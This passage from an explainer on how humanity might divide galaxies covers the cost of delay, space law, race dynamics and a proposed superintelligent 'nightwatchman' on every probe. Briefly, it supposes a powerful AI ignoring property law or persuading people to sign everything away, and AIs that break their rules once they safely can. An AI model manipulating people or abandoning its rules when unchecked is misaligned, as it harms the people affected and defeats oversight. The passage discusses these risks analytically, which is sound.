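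Waiting a thousand years would lose only about 4,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, or one in five million, on the earlier estimate of about four a year. In return, people could see how owners used the first stars and correct the rules before allocating many more. That makes this rule the most promising of the five for the quality of use. It is also the hardest to keep, because the winners of the first round might become strong enough to control the second, and someone has to stop them from taking whatever nobody has released yet.

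### Would today's property survive?

A more basic objection is that present property rights may mean nothing after a jump in AI capability. They are entries in government databases, and they hold because states can enforce them. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had better weapons. An AI far more powerful than any state might ignore the databases or persuade people to sign everything away. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

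Scott Alexander accepts that property might not survive, but argues that the possibility that it will should be taken seriously. Companies train their AIs to follow written rules, such as serving users well and obeying the law. If that training still worked in much more powerful systems, they would obey property law too. The officials and shareholders in charge would also mostly be rich, and nobody would have much time to design a new social order.

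Alexander's reply shows how property could survive, but it depends on getting an AI to keep following its rules once it could safely break them, which companies haven't worked out how to do. The objection also applies to every rule here except first come, first served, because equal shares, for example, are also entries in a database. Buying shares in AI companies today to own a galaxy therefore looks like a poor bet, whatever division one thinks is fair.

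### The cost of waiting

If so much depends on the rule, it seems sensible to take time over it. The best-known estimate of what time costs appears to point the other way. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculates how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could support as computer simulations. He takes 10¹³ stars, 10⁴² operations a second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each human mind:

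10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3×10⁹ seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁹ lives a second. With ten billion biological humans around each star and no simulations, the figure is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

These people never exist, so none of them dies. The figure therefore matters only to someone who thinks creating happy people is good, and who doesn't value each of them less because there are many others or because they live far in the future.

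Even for such a person, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of what they could support. Reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth more than that. In a similar comparison, Pablo (2023) estimates that a decade's delay loses perhaps a billionth of the attainable value. At the rate of four galaxies lost per year of delay, a one-point reduction in risk is worth 200 million galaxies, or about 50 million years of delay.

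Bostrom's conclusion applies to more than extinction, because he counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential risk. A bad division of the universe could do that. If more thought would raise the share of possible value that people could expect to achieve from 5% to 6%, it would justify waiting more than 900 million years, given how slowly the reachable universe shrinks. If value is bounded, there is even less hurry, because a single solar system might be nearly enough.

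The exception is for people who care mainly about those already alive. Someone who dies before the technology arrives gets nothing from it, so Bostrom thinks a utilitarian with this view should weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that today's people die of old age. That is a reason to hurry with medicine, and perhaps with AI, but it gives almost no reason to rush to use distant galaxies, because a person could live for an extremely long time on a tiny part of the Sun's output.

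### Postponing the decision

MacAskill wants to delay the decision mostly because nobody knows the right answer yet. He asks whether future generations and digital minds should get shares, what owners may do with theirs, and how many star systems people should keep as nature reserves, and says he has no good answers. Large-scale space settlement may start only a few years after leaders realise it is coming, so he would like countries to restrict the use of space resources in advance. The restrictions could take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

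He would also put an expiry date on any major new rule. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary made countries other than the United States more willing to join.

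#### What the law says now

The main agreement in force is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, including Mercury, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means".

The treaty doesn't settle whether a company may own part of Mercury, or metal it has dug up there. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, lawyers until recently read the ban as covering both, because private property depends on a state to guarantee it. Common Wealth, a left-wing think tank that wants to keep space as a commons, accuses the space industry of trying to reinterpret the treaty.

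Several governments have chosen the other reading. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that the United States gave its citizens and companies property rights in space resources in 2015, and that Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws to attract space-mining companies. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have set stricter rules on natural resources, but the biggest space powers never joined it. The Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for dividing anything up, and any country can leave it with a year's notice.

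MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws to make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks this might meet little resistance now. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that countries care much less about gains in the distant future, so they may be willing to give them up as a sign of goodwill. 80,000 Hours is less hopeful about delaying activity closer to Earth, where companies expect profits and armies want satellites.

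#### The problem of the hasty rival

If everyone waits a year before launching probes to other galaxies, humanity loses four galaxies, but a side that waits alone may lose all of them. For example, suppose two countries can send equally fast probes to every galaxy, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The country that launches a day earlier gets every galaxy.

The other side could catch up only by launching faster probes. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light would take about 110 years to overtake one that left a year earlier at 99%, and it would need 3.5 times the energy per kilogram. The first side could expect this and spend more on speed too, so a failed treaty could lead to the race it was meant to prevent.

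Inside the solar system, there is more time to react. MacAskill describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Cooperation is much easier when the game repeats and each side can see what the other has done. Large factories and launch sites are hard to hide. If a cheat's industry in space doubles every year, it grows only 6% in the first month, and others who notice by then can still respond. After five years it is 32 times its original size, and it may be too late to respond.

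MacAskill also argues that a leading country should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie. This argument is convincing for leaders who need little more beyond a certain amount. A leader who took the linear view and didn't mind risk would be indifferent between the two, and so harder to bring into an agreement.

Agreements also break down. In an Astral Codex Ten post about pausing AI development, Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that a pause should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. A few decades might be long enough to agree on a first stage of releasing resources, but not to decide how all the universe's resources should be used.

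People also have to reach an agreement before the first settlers leave. Hanson points out that as long as industry near Earth is growing quickly, richer latecomers with better technology can overrun anyone who leaves early. Once that growth slows, latecomers can't catch settlers who are moving away at a large fraction of the speed of light, and threats or rewards from home will have little effect on those settlers.

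#### A guard on every probe

The *AI 2040* supplement suggests that every probe should carry its own enforcer. Forethought develops the idea and calls the enforcer a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and their property. The nightwatchman would be a superintelligent AI that remained stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would stop probes from leaving without a copy of itself, prevent a few extreme harms, such as astronomical suffering, and otherwise let people live as they liked. It could also enforce contracts between galaxies, which might otherwise fail because news of a broken promise can take millions of years to arrive.

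An enforcer like this could make any of the rules for dividing the stars work, including release in stages. But creating one would be an enormous decision to make early, since colonists could never overrule it. Forethought would allow updates from a legitimate authority. Someone may rewrite the rules for their own benefit if updates are too easy, but making them too hard may leave an early mistake permanent. The AI would also have to watch every large factory closely enough to recognise a forbidden weapon or launcher.

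Even if each of 10²² star systems had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, about ten billion would. Forethought uses this kind of reasoning to argue that colonies need guards, but the guards could go wrong too. One flaw in identical guards could affect every system at once, while using different designs would create more chances for one of them to be faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only their narrow set of rules, and nobody can give such guarantees today. Until somebody can, a ban on launches beyond the solar system would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would have only one star system to watch.
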